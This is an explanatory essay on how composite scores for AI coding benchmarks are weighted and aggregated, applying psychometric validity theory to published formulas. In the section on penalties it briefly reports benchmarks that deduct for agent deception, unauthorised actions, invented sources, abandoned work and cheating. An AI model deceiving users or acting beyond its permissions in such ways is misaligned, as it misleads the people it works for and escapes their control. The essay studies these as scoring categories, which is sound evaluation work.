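# Composite Scores for AI Coding Ability: Weights, Aggregation and Validity

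## What a composite score is and what it means for one to be valid

A composite score is one number calculated from several separately measured components. An IQ is a composite, and so is a university's place in a league table. Governments rank countries this way so often that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a handbook on how to construct such numbers. An AI coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks and a procedure for grading whatever a model submits. Its developers often combine the grades into a composite score, which readers use to rank the models.

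A composite score usually starts from results on hidden tests. The model receives a task, such as a bug report and the relevant code, and writes a solution. The benchmark's software runs the solution against tests the model never saw, and the task counts as solved if they all pass. The share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt is called pass@1. Careful researchers average pass@1 over repeated runs, because a language model's output is partly random and the model can fail a task it solved before.

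A test result shows little about whether a colleague could maintain the code or whether it opens a security hole that no test covers. Benchmark authors can assess these qualities with static analysis tools and rubrics. Static analysis tools examine source code without running it and count things such as nested branches, duplicated lines and style guide violations. A rubric is a written list of criteria that carry points ("reuses the existing helper function" might earn two). Human graders can apply it, but they are slow and expensive, so benchmark authors often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

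Each instrument covers something that the others miss, and a reader who has to choose a model wants one answer. Suppose, then, that a benchmark's authors measure the percentage of tasks solved (T), a static-analysis score (S) and a judge's rating (J), each from 0 to 100, and publish

0.6 × T + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × J.

Model A scores 60, 90 and 70, for a composite of 68.0. Model B scores 66, 70 and 65, for a composite of 66.6. Model A ranks higher although model B solves more of the tasks. Whether that is a flaw or intended depends on what the composite should represent.

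In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, the attribute that a score should represent is called its construct. Here the construct is coding ability, which nobody can observe directly. Reliability is the share of the differences between scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of its construct. A benchmark that graded only indentation could be very reliable, producing the same ranking on every rerun, but it would have little validity as a measure of coding ability.

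### Three accounts of validity

In the first half of the twentieth century, testers mostly checked a test against a criterion, which is an outcome outside the test such as school grades, or checked that its questions sampled a defined body of content. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses qualities that no criterion or body of content fully defines. Coding ability seems to be one of these qualities. For example, a maintainer's decision to merge a patch depends on the quality of the code, but also on the maintainer's free time and taste.

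Their solution was a set of stated laws, which they called a nomological network, that tie the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. At least some of the laws must involve observables, or there is nothing to check. Their worked example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. Further findings favour anxiety. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. If it measured ambition, it should also correlate with social class and vocational aims, but it hardly does, and these weak correlations are as much a part of the evidence as the strong ones.

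A network for coding ability might begin with the predictions that models with higher scores also do better on other coding benchmarks with different tasks, and that maintainers merge more of their patches. Scores should also hardly change when someone rewords the tasks or changes the required output format. Suppose model A scores higher than model B, but maintainers merge fewer of A's patches. Cronbach and Meehl's account allows three explanations, and the result alone doesn't show which is right. The benchmark may not measure coding ability, the theory linking ability to merging may be wrong, or the study may have been a bad test of that theory, for instance because model A got the harder bugs.

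They also warned against looking for a single validity coefficient. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined to exclude knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 16%, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, the same calculation gives a tentative minimum of 36% for the share that creativity explains. That share is then between 36% and 84%, and more studies would narrow the range.

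According to the 1955 paper, a test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching raises both test scores and schoolwork, but it was a poor measure if coaching raises only the scores. A developer who trains a model on benchmark-like tasks is running much the same experiment, even if nobody measures whether the model's other coding work also improves. The paper also argues that people need a shared network to validate a test publicly. If one person uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it doesn't. People who disagree about whether readable code is part of coding ability have the same problem when they interpret the scores of 68.0 and 66.6.

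Psychologists have mostly not carried out this programme, so AI researchers cannot simply copy them. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow the 1955 advice, and that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is therefore unknown.

Forty years after Cronbach and Meehl, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* combined the separate kinds of validity into one, treating evidence about both content and criteria as evidence about what a score means. Messick also used "score" broadly enough to cover attributes of objects and institutions as well as people, so his scheme is easier to apply to software than Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 definition of a construct as an attribute of people.

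Messick named two ways a measure can go wrong. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as when a coding benchmark consists entirely of short puzzles. Its scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. One form of this is irrelevant difficulty. A history test in dense prose penalises poor readers, and a benchmark with a strict answer format penalises models that code well but format badly. Another form is irrelevant easiness, and Messick's example was a reading passage that some pupils already know. A model whose training data included the benchmark's tasks has the same advantage.

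What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct a test is meant to measure, and Messick thought this "tricky and contentious". For example, skill in communicating mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers had adopted as a goal. Similarly, code style contaminates a measure of whether a model can produce working programs, but it should count when the construct is the ability to do a software engineer's job.

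His unified validity has six aspects. Four concern whether the tasks represent the domain, whether they call on the mental processes they should, whether results carry over to other tasks and settings, and whether scores relate to outside measures as theory predicts. A fifth, the structural aspect, matters most for composites. It requires a scoring rule to combine performances in the same way the underlying abilities combine. An ordinary total assumes that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and that assumption needs justifying like any other. In the example above, 20 extra points for tidy code more than cancel a six-point deficit in working solutions. Judging the rule also requires deciding whether one ability produces all the components, in which case they should correlate, or whether the components together define the construct, in which case they need not.

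The last aspect is the consequences of using the scores. Messick held that bad effects count against validity only when they stem from one of his two defects. When a company drops a model because of a low score, the developer's lost sale is evidence against the score if the model is capable but lost points because of the answer format, but not if the model really does write worse code.

Not everyone accepts uses and consequences as part of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the term has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it, and that both theory and practice have suffered. The professional standards of the American educational and psychological associations include both. Shepard (2016) reports in *Evaluating test validity* that they define validity as support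 for "the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests", and she considers it progress that they join interpretation and use. For someone reading a leaderboard, the disagreement is largely about terminology. A bank that wants to choose a coding assistant by its score needs evidence that the score tracks coding ability and separate evidence that the score is a good basis for the choice, whether or not it calls both "validity".

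The third account, in Kane's (1990) *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, starts from the complaint that the literature explained at length how to collect each kind of validity evidence but gave little help in choosing which kind to collect. Researchers therefore tended to gather whatever evidence was easy to get, and nobody could tell when they had enough.

Kane's remedy is to write down the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, including every assumption, which he called the interpretive argument. The next step is to evaluate that reasoning in a validity argument, which should focus evidence on the weakest parts. On this view, validity belongs to a claim made from a score. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same benchmark can therefore support one claim but not another.

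In 1992 Kane illustrated the method with a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus, and worked through seven assumptions. Messick objected that none of them concerned the total score, in which good marks on some algebra skills make up for poor marks on others. An argument can therefore look complete and still omit the step where the scores are added. This is a weakness of the method, because the person listing the assumptions may miss an important one. Messick's six aspects are a good check on the list.

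### What "model A codes better than model B" takes for granted

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, groups the inferences into four types: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. The claim that model A codes better than model B because it scored 68.0 and model B scored 66.6 depends on all four.

The first step is scoring, which turns the submitted code into 68.0. This assumes that correct programs pass the hidden tests and wrong ones fail, that the judge rates better code higher, and that it makes sense to weight and add the results this way.

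The next step is from the observed score to the expected score, the average that a model would reach over endless reruns on the same tasks. Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks, and each model solves 40 of them half the time and always solves or always fails the rest. The percentage of tasks solved then varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for each model, or 2.2 points for the difference between the two. Multiplied by the weight of 0.6, the latter becomes 1.3 points on the composite. With a single run per model, Model A's lead of 1.4 points is about the size of this noise from the tests, not counting any noise from the judge. Ten runs per model would cut the test noise to about 0.4 points.

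Reruns don't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks, and "codes better" is a claim about coding tasks in general. If the 200 tasks were a random draw from a large pool, endless reruns would still leave a standard error of about 3.1 points on model A's percentage of tasks solved. Part of that error cancels in a comparison, because both models attempt the same tasks. The larger worry is that the pool may not resemble the work. If every task is a small bug fix in a popular Python library, statistics can support the claim only for other such fixes. Applying it to designing a new system or repairing an old one in another language is extrapolation, and requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

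Finally, a team that decides to switch to model A assumes that the difference is large enough to matter, applies to its own kind of code, and outweighs price and the trouble of switching. The team must also want what the formula rewards. A team that cares mainly about working solutions should probably choose model B.

### How much of this benchmark papers report

The best evidence on current practice is *Measuring what Matters*, a review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences to 522, first by keyword and then with a language model. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark for language models. Only about 25 of those (5.7%) cover code generation, so the results describe language-model benchmarks in general. The papers date from 2018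 to 2024, and the review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Four of the figures matter here, and the paper's appendix lets readers check most of them. The appendix also compares two independent reviewers' answers for 46 papers. The last column gives the reviewers' agreement as a kappa, where 0 is the level expected from random guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Finding | Share in the text | Counts in the appendix | Kappa |
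|---|---|---|---|
| The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% | 348 of 445 | 0.07 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% | 225 contested, 203 widely agreed, 27 with no definition | 0.32 |
| The phenomenon has several parts | 61.2% | 278 of 454 responses | 0.38 |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | none | none |

The 78.2% figure is unreliable because two experts reading the same paper agreed on whether it contained an explicit definition only 54% of the time. The 47.8% is reported inconsistently. In the results section it is a share of the papers that offer a definition, but in a later passage it is a share of all benchmarks. The appendix counts match neither description, since they put contested definitions at 53% when the 27 are left out. The data support no estimate more precise than "about half". Even that share is a problem for anyone hoping to validate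 a benchmark publicly, because Cronbach and Meehl's condition was that users share an understanding of the construct.

The 61.2% refers to phenomena that authors present as having several parts, such as an "agentic" ability that includes recognising what a user wants and producing structured output. It is not the share of benchmarks that publish a composite score. Most authors who divide a phenomenon measure the parts separately (261 responses against 46), but the paper does not tally how they then combine them.

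Only 16.0% of these papers report any uncertainty estimate or statistical test, so most do not justify the step from observed to expected score. Only 17.1% drew any of their tasks at random, although reviewers agreed poorly on this item too.

Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers include a comparison with a more realistic setting, but this figure overstates the field's evidence on extrapolation. The appendix suggests that it is mostly made up of 119 benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves. Only 23 compared their results with results from real use.

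## Write down the formula: how current coding composites are calculated

Anyone can start checking the scoring step on paper by writing out the whole formula, from the single test up to the published score, and marking every number that somebody chose. In the invented formula 0.6 × T + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × J, the three weights are the obvious choices, but somebody also decided how many tasks of each kind count towards T, how many style warnings take S from 90 to 80, and how many points each rubric item adds to J. Published composites also contain these less obvious choices, but most of the reasons their authors give are for the weights.

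### Weights and the reasons for them

The simplest composites split the score in two. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProjDevBench*, gave coding agents 20 software projects to build or complete from a written specification. (A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands.) Automated tests produce an execution score. A code review, partly by an LLM judge, checks for breaches of the specification such as the use of a forbidden library. The final score is

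0.8 × execution + 0.2 × code review.

The agent Codex, running the model GPT-5, scored 76.73 for execution and 82.31 for following the rules, which gives a composite of 77.85 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Lu and colleagues chose this split because they think working programs should come first but breaking the rules should still lower the score. That justifies giving execution more than half of the weight, but it would justify 0.7 or 0.9 as well as 0.8.

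This composite also has weights that don't appear in the formula. Tests carry different numbers of points within the execution score. In the published overall scores, easy projects, where the agent starts with part of the code, count for three quarters, and hard projects, where it starts from nothing, count for one quarter. A plain average over 15 easy and 5 hard projects would give the same weights. These weights affect the ranking. Among agents running GPT-5, Augment beats Cursor by 72.35 to 71.85, but Cursor would win by 71.8 to 67.8 if easy and hard projects counted equally.

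Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, combine scores from five categories. PETSc is a library of routines for solving large scientific equations, often on many processors at once. Correctness has a weight of 0.35, adherence to the library's conventions 0.20, and speed, code quality and choice of algorithm 0.15 each. Correctness and adherence to conventions have the largest weights because failures there can make scientific code unusable in production. Again, this reason supports the order of the weights but not their exact sizes. Zhang and colleagues call the weights the benchmark's policy and let users change them. They also warn that the composite does not replace the category scores, because a program can run fast and earn a moderate total while ignoring PETSc's conventions.

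*AgentX* (2026), a report by the team behind an agent system that improves recommendations in the Kuaishou app, gives a longer list of weights. The team scores its own coding agent on eight factors, using an in-house measure and not a public benchmark. The team first graded each factor by severity, with S as the most serious grade.

| What the factor records | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| References to data fields that do not exist | S | 22% |
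| Extra repair rounds before the code matches the plan | S | 18% |
| Whether a person had to step in | S | 18% |
| Breaches of the codebase's structural conventions | A | 12% |
| Number of trial builds | A | 10% |
| Corrections to calls in the in-house ranking language | A | 8% |
| Breaches of C++ shorthand conventions | B | 6% |
| Corrections of C++ syntax | B | 6% |

The three S factors carry 58% of the weight because the team thinks they most directly threaten the agent's ability to work reliably without supervision. The grades give a reason to penalize an invented data field more than a syntax slip, but not to give one S factor 22% and the others 18%, or to give some A factors 8% and others 12%.

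Only one of these composites has weights that supposedly came from data. Zibaeirad (2025), in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, has several models propose a patch for a security flaw and picks the patch with the highest value of

0.2 × ROUGE + 0.2 × CodeBLEU + 0.3 × complexity + 0.3 × length.

ROUGE and CodeBLEU measure how closely a patch resembles a reference patch, the first as text and the second as code. Complexity counts the independent paths through the code. None of the formula's four terms involves running the patch. Zibaeirad describes the weights as "determined empirically on real-world patches". Unlike an argument about priorities, an empirical procedure could in principle justify choosing 0.3 over 0.25. But the explanation accompanying the formula omits which outcome the weights were supposed to predict and which alternatives did worse. It is another argument about priorities,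 based on the claims that resemblance is weak evidence that a patch works and that a maintainable patch should be about as complex as one a person would write.

### Numbers inside the components

Weights are easy to find because they appear in the last line of the formula, but numbers deeper in the calculation can matter more. The PETSc framework is a good example because Zhang and colleagues publish so many of these numbers.

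A program first has to pass four gates, which are conditions that set the whole score to zero when it fails any of them. It must compile, run without crashing, handle memory safely and use the library's basic calls properly. Of 54 attempts by three models, 25 scored zero at this stage. For the rest, the framework compares the program's numerical output with a reference answer and converts the relative error ε into a score of

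e^(−ε/τ),

where τ is a tolerance with a default of 0.001. An error of 0.1% therefore scores 0.37. With a tolerance of 0.01, the same error would score 0.90. Correctness accounts for 35 of the 100 points, so this one change would raise the composite by about 19 points, more than the entire weight of speed.

That calculation assumes that once a program passes the gates, its correctness score depends only on numerical accuracy. The published formula could also be read as including the passed gates in the average, but then no program that passed them could score below about 73 on correctness, and the reported scores go down to 33.

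For speed, a program gets full marks up to 0.5 seconds, 0.8 at one second, 0.6 at two and 0.2 at four, with linear interpolation between those points. All three models scored between 86 and 100 on speed, so these thresholds hardly separate them.

Some of the weights in this framework vary. Within a category, each score is weighted by a confidence value, which the LLM judge supplies for six of the eight quality checks. For example, the judge might rate a program's algorithm at 0.9 and its choice of solver at 0.5. If it is equally confident in both ratings, the category score is 0.70. If its confidence is 0.9 in the first and 0.6 in the second, the score is 0.74, so two programs with identical ratings can get different composites.

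The factors in *AgentX* need similar conversions. One trial build scores 1, two score 0.5 and three or more score 0. This factor has a weight of 10%, so the second and third builds each lower the total by five points, and further builds have no effect. *AgentX* calls human intervention a "hard binary gate", but an agent that needed intervention loses only 18 points and can still score 82. For the other six factors, *AgentX* states only that the score falls as the count rises, so an outsider couldn't recalculate the total.

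The patch-repair score has the same kind of gap. ROUGE and CodeBLEU run from 0 to 1, but complexity and length are counts. If the formula used raw line counts, a 40-line patch would get 12 points for its length and at most 0.4 for its resemblance to the reference. Zibaeirad presumably converted the counts first, but neither the formula nor the definitions of the four metrics include a conversion. They also don't specify whether a longer patch should score higher or lower.

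### Penalties

Some authors subtract for failures instead of adding for successes. Sun (2026), in *SQBench*, tests agents on 220 tasks from office work, data analysis, research, software engineering and several industries. Completion, from 0 to 1, is the degree to which the result meets the task's functional requirements. Then

Performance = max(0, Completion − Risk Penalty).

The risk penalty is a sum over ten kinds of misconduct or carelessness, each of which adds a fixed amount. Deception and unauthorised actions add 1.0 each, and invented facts or sources add 0.8. Overconfidence and stopping before the work is done add 0.6 each. Ignoring or inventing a tool's output adds 0.5, as does mixing up material from different tasks. Breaking a format instruction adds 0.4, wasting resources 0.3, and leaving a process that nobody can audit 0.2.

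An agent that completes a task but breaks a format instruction scores 0.6. Each kind of fault counts once per task, however often the agent commits it. Because scores can't fall below zero, an agent that does half the task and invents a source gets 0, the same as one that delivers nothing.

The sizes of these ten penalties have no effect on the benchmark's main ranking. Sun uses Performance only for diagnosis and ranks models by the share of tasks they complete fully with no penalty, so a penalty of 0.2 disqualifies a result just as one of 1.0 does. Across 27 model configurations, 113 of the 2,348 fully completed results (4.8%) failed because of a risk.

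The ranking uses a different set of chosen weights: 0.2 for the pass rate on 100 basic tasks, 0.6 for the pass rate on 60 multi-step workflows and 0.2 for the pass rate on 60 industry scenarios. A workflow task thus counts five times as much as a basic task and three times as much as an industry task. Sun explains that the industry scenarios get only 0.2 because they comprise only 60 tasks in four industries. But the workflow group gets three times that weight and also has only 60 tasks in four fields, one of which is software engineering.

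### Composites of whole benchmarks

A composite can also combine whole benchmarks, each with its own scoring rule. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The current version, 5.0.1, dates from November and has the same weights.

| Category | Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase: multi-week business projects | 15% |
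| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA: workflows across business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf: tasks based on long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0: tasks at a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: research tasks at a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset: physics problems | 10% |
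| General | AA-Omniscience: share of correct answers | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience: avoidance of false answers | 5% |
| General | HLE-Diamond: expert exam questions | 10% |

Coding makes up a quarter of the index, with 15% for FrontierCode and 10% for Terminal-Bench. Artificial Analysis gives no argument for these weights. A ten-point gain on FrontierCode adds 1.5 points to the index, and the same gain on Terminal-Bench adds 1.0. But a single Terminal-Bench task counts for more, because Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks and FrontierCode has 132. Solving one Terminal-Bench task adds about 0.15 points, while full marks on a FrontierCode task add 0.11. Programming skill probably affects more than the coding quarter, since the largest science benchmark also has models work at a command line.

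AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which come from pairwise comparisons as in chess, so the index also uses a normalising constant to convert them to values between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis calculates (Elo − 500) / 2000 and limits the result to that range. A gain of 100 Elo points then adds 0.75 points to the index. With a divisor of 1,000 it would add 1.5, so the divisor acts as a second weight. These amounts are small, but the two leading models were only one point apart at launch, at 58 and 57.

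Artificial Analysis' other composite, the Coding Agent Index, is specific to coding. *Coding Agent Index Methodology* defines version 2.1, current since November 2026, as the plain average of three benchmarks: FrontierCode-AA 2.0 (132 tasks), Terminal-Bench 4.1 (66) and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA (124). Each task is attempted three times, and each row of the leaderboard is an agent with particular settings rather than a model alone. SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which makes up a third of the score, consists of questions about how a codebase works, and an agent that changes the project's tracked files while answering fails the task.

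Each benchmark defines success differently. On Terminal-Bench, a task counts only if every test passes. The 124 questions have 1,306 rubric criteria in total, between ten and eleven per question on average, and an answer that misses any of its criteria scores zero. FrontierCode gives partial credit, but only to solutions that pass all blocking criteria (Cognition, *FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). Attempts that run out of time or end in a safety refusal also score zero. Some of the tasks involve finding and exploiting security holes, so an agent that could solve such a task but declines it gets the same score as one that can't. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of blocked attempts, so readers can calculate the most that refusals could have lowered a score. If 2% of attempts were blocked, the loss is at most two points.

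The case for this index is that agents perform differently on questions, code changes and command-line work. That supports measuring all three and publishing the scores separately, as the company does, but it doesn't justify equal weights. The Intelligence Index weights FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench in a 3-to-2 ratio, while the Coding Agent Index weights them equally. Suppose one system scores 50 on FrontierCode and 40 on Terminal-Bench, and another scores 40 and 52. The first ranks higher with 3-to-2 weights, by 46.0 to 44.8, but the second ranks higher with equal weights, by 46 to 45.

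### COMPASS, a small composite with published data

A reader needs both the component scores and the weights to see what a formula does. *COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) gives both, and the benchmark is small enough to work through by hand. It dates from August 2025 and covers three models that newer ones have long since replaced, so their scores are used here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

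The benchmark consists of 50 problems from public programming contests that the testing company Codility held between 2011 and 2021. Each model wrote 64 Python solutions to each problem, spread over four versions of the prompt, which makes 3,200 solutions per model. Every solution gets three scores:

- Correctness is the percentage of ordinary tests that it passes.
- Efficiency is the percentage of tests with very large inputs that it passes within strict time limits, which come from expert solutions.
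- Quality is a rating from 1 to 10 by the static analysis tool CodeScene, rescaled to run from 1 to 100.

The composite is the plain average of the three scores. One of them, quality, is itself a composite, which CodeScene calculates from nesting, duplication, function length and many other measures, using Codility's internal settings. The weights of these measures are also part of the formula, but Meaden and colleagues don't list them.

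The table gives each model's mean score and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation.

| Model | Correctness | Efficiency | Quality | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 95.6 ± 17.4 | 93.0 ± 21.5 | 89.2 ± 12.9 | 92.3 ± 15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 ± 20.3 | 85.4 ± 30.3 | 93.2 ± 5.9 | 90.4 ± 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.2 ± 36.5 | 35.4 ± 39.1 | 92.3 ± 6.2 | 66.1 ± 23.8 |

The composites in the last column are slightly lower than the averages of the three means. The means average 92.6 for o4-mini-high, against a listed composite of 92.3. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures are 90.8 and 90.4, and for Claude Opus 4 they are 66.6 and 66.1. If every solution had all three scores, the two calculations would agree apart from rounding. Perhaps some solutions had no quality rating and counted as zero in the composite, but that is a guess. The ranking is the same either way.

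Meaden and colleagues also found that, across the pooled solutions, correctness and efficiency correlate at 0.655, correctness and quality at 0.089, and efficiency and quality at 0.022. These correlations differ between models. The correlation between correctness and efficiency is 0.809 for o4-mini-high but 0.503 for Claude Opus 4. Correctness and quality are unrelated for o4-mini-high (−0.014) and moderately related for Claude Opus 4 (0.359).

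Meaden and colleagues report some of the statistics for these correlations incorrectly. They say each pooled correlation is based on 3,200 solutions, but that is the number per model, and the pooled total is 9,600. They also report p < .001 for all three, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation this strong less than once in a thousand times. That can't be right for the correlation of 0.022, which would have a p-value of about 0.21 with 3,200 independent solutions and about 0.03 with 9,600. The correlation is still close to zero, so they are right to describe quality as nearly unrelated to the other two components.

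Their second analysis is a principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of the components that capture the most variation. The loadings measure how much each component contributes to a combination.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation | 55.4% | 33.1% | 11.4% |
| Loading of correctness | 0.705 | −0.033 | 0.708 |
| Loading of efficiency | 0.699 | −0.134 | −0.702 |
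| Loading of quality | 0.118 | 0.990 | −0.071 |

The first combination is essentially correctness plus efficiency, the second is quality alone, and the third is the difference between correctness and efficiency. Three unrelated components would each account for 33.3% of the variation, and quality comes very close to that. The shares and loadings follow mathematically from the three correlations, so the analysis adds no evidence beyond the earlier result, although Meaden and colleagues treat it as confirmation that the benchmark should have three dimensions.

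### The chosen numbers by kind

The table sorts the main choices in these composites by what they do.

| Kind | Composite | Chosen numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Lu and colleagues | 0.8 and 0.2; about three easy projects for each hard one |
| Weights | Zhang and colleagues | 0.35, 0.20 and three of 0.15; confidence values within categories |
| Weights | *AgentX* | 22, 18, 18, 12, 10, 8, 6 and 6% |
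| Weights | Zibaeirad | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Weights | Sun | 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 on three groups of tasks |
| Weights | Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | 25% for coding, split into 15 and 10 |
| Weights | Artificial Analysis, Coding Agent Index | one third each |
| Weights | Meaden and colleagues | one third each |
| Thresholds | Zhang and colleagues | four gates; run times of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 seconds |
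| Thresholds | *AgentX* | no credit after one human intervention or from the third trial build |
| Thresholds | Artificial Analysis, Coding Agent Index | all criteria met on repository questions |
| Thresholds | Meaden and colleagues | time limits based on expert solutions |
| Penalties | Sun | ten deductions from 0.2 to 1.0, with a floor at zero |
| Penalties | Artificial Analysis, Coding Agent Index | zero for errors, timeouts, refusals and cheating |
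| Normalising constants | Zhang and colleagues | error tolerance of 0.001 |
| Normalising constants | Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | 500 and 2,000 for Elo ratings |
| Normalising constants | Meaden and colleagues | quality rescaled from 1–10 to 1–100 |

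## Decide whether the components measure one ability or define an index

The components of a composite score may all be products of one ability, or they may together define what the score measures. A psychologist adds up vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzle scores because she thinks intelligence produces all three, so it is a problem for her if they hardly correlate. A sociologist adds up education, income and occupational prestige because he thinks they together make up a person's socioeconomic status, which doesn't require them to correlate. Whoever builds a coding composite has to choose between these views before anyone can say whether a correlation of 0.1 between test results and code style is a problem.

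### What the two models imply

The psychologist has a reflective model in mind, in which one attribute, η, causes every component score:

x_i = λ_i η + ε_i.

The loading λ_i is how strongly the attribute affects component i. The term ε_i is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a skill that only this component requires. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) traces the model to Charles Spearman's 1904 analysis of intelligence tests. The model suits such tests because a person who became more intelligent should do better on all of them, while someone who memorised a dictionary would raise one score without becoming more intelligent.

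The sociologist's model is formative, and the causation runs the other way:

η = Σ γ_i x_i + ζ.

Here γ_i is the effect of component i on the attribute, and ζ is everything else that contributes to it, such as inherited wealth. A pay rise improves a person's socioeconomic status, but having high status does not give a person a degree.

In the reflective model, two components can correlate only through η if the ε terms are unrelated to η and to each other. If every variable is also scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two components is the product of their loadings, λ_i λ_j. Three intelligence tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A component that correlates with none of the others must have a loading near zero, so it carries almost no information about the attribute.

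The formative equation doesn't restrict how the components correlate, because they are its inputs. Income and education correlate in most countries, but an index of socioeconomic status would make just as much sense if they didn't. Very high correlations make it hard to separate the effects of the components.

The same difference affects Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for how well the parts of a test hang together. For k standardised components with an average correlation of r̄,

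α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄).

The three intelligence tests have an average correlation of 0.49 and an alpha of 0.74. In the reflective model, alpha estimates the reliability of the total, though the estimate is slightly too low when the loadings differ. In the formative model, alpha does not estimate reliability, and three unrelated components with an alpha of zero can still form a sensible index.

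Dropping a component also affects the two kinds of score differently. Without the first intelligence test, alpha falls to 0.59, so the total is less precise, but it still measures intelligence. If the sociologist drops income, a rich shopkeeper who left school at 16 falls down the ranking, because the index now measures something else. Bollen and Bauldry's example is social interaction, measured as time spent with friends, family, coworkers and strangers. Leaving out any of the four changes what the total means.

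High correlations don't prove a reflective model, though low ones count against it. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) list other ways scores can be related. For instance, tests may draw on partly overlapping mental processes, or the things they measure may affect each other directly. A low alpha also doesn't turn a set of measures into a formative index. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, complains that researchers draw this conclusion when they may have written bad reflective measures.

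### Why a formative model needs outcomes

Researchers can estimate a reflective model from the components alone, because the loadings determine the correlations between components. Three components have three correlations, just enough to calculate three loadings, so the model normally fits perfectly and the data can't test it. Four components have six correlations for four loadings, so the data can test the model. For example, r₁₂ × r₃₄ should equal r₁₃ × r₂₄. Most coding composites that divide quality into three parts therefore have too few components to test whether those components measure one ability.

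A formative model is worse off, however many components it has. Nobody observes η, and the weights have no effect on the components' correlations. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 therefore fit the data exactly as well as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. To choose between them, researchers need to observe something that η affects. Suppose there are two such outcomes:

y₁ = η + ε₁ and y₂ = β η + ε₂.

Replacing η with its formula gives

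y₁ = Σ γ_i x_i + (ζ + ε₁) and y₂ = Σ β γ_i x_i + (β ζ + ε₂).

A regression of y₁ on the components now recovers the weights. But with only this outcome, researchers couldn't separate ζ, the part of the attribute that the components miss, from ε₁, the noise in y₁. The second outcome lets them do so if the two outcomes' noise terms are unrelated. Any correlation that remains between the outcomes after accounting for the components must then come from ζ. The second outcome also provides a test, because both regressions should give the same weights apart from the constant factor β.

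Bollen and Bauldry illustrate this with survey answers from 483 Americans about their health. Three questions cover doctor visits and spells of hospitalisation or disability, which plausibly affect how people perceive their own health. Two more measure the outcomes, which are self-rated health and satisfaction with health.

Because formative models need outcomes, the meaning of the attribute they estimate depends on the chosen outcome as much as on the components. The sociologist David Heise raised this objection in 1972, pointing out that the estimated attribute is simply the combination of components that best predicts that outcome. Suppose a company uses a benchmark's test results and style scores, on the same scale, to predict how well its models' code does in use. Test results might get nine times the weight of style when the outcome is freedom from user-reported bugs, but only a quarter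 of the weight of style when the outcome is how quickly colleagues can modify the code. The two regressions would define "coding ability" differently and could rank the same models in a different order.

### Is formative measurement really measurement?

Formative models spread through psychology after a 1991 article by Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox. They argued that the standard advice on choosing measures, such as keeping those that correlate well, assumes that the trait being measured causes the scores. Applied to an index, this advice can lead to dropping a component first when it covers something no other component does. Ten years later, Adamantios Diamantopoulos and Heidi Winklhofer proposed a procedure for constructing an index, in which developers define the content, choose components that cover all of it, check that the components don't duplicate each other, and test the index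 against outside variables.

Edwards earlier treated formative measurement as potentially viable but came to think that researchers should abandon it. In one argument, he compares an index to a badly written survey question. If a manager has to give a single rating for an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness, nobody can tell what a middling rating means. Survey designers would split the question into three, but averaging the three answers into an index makes the result ambiguous again.

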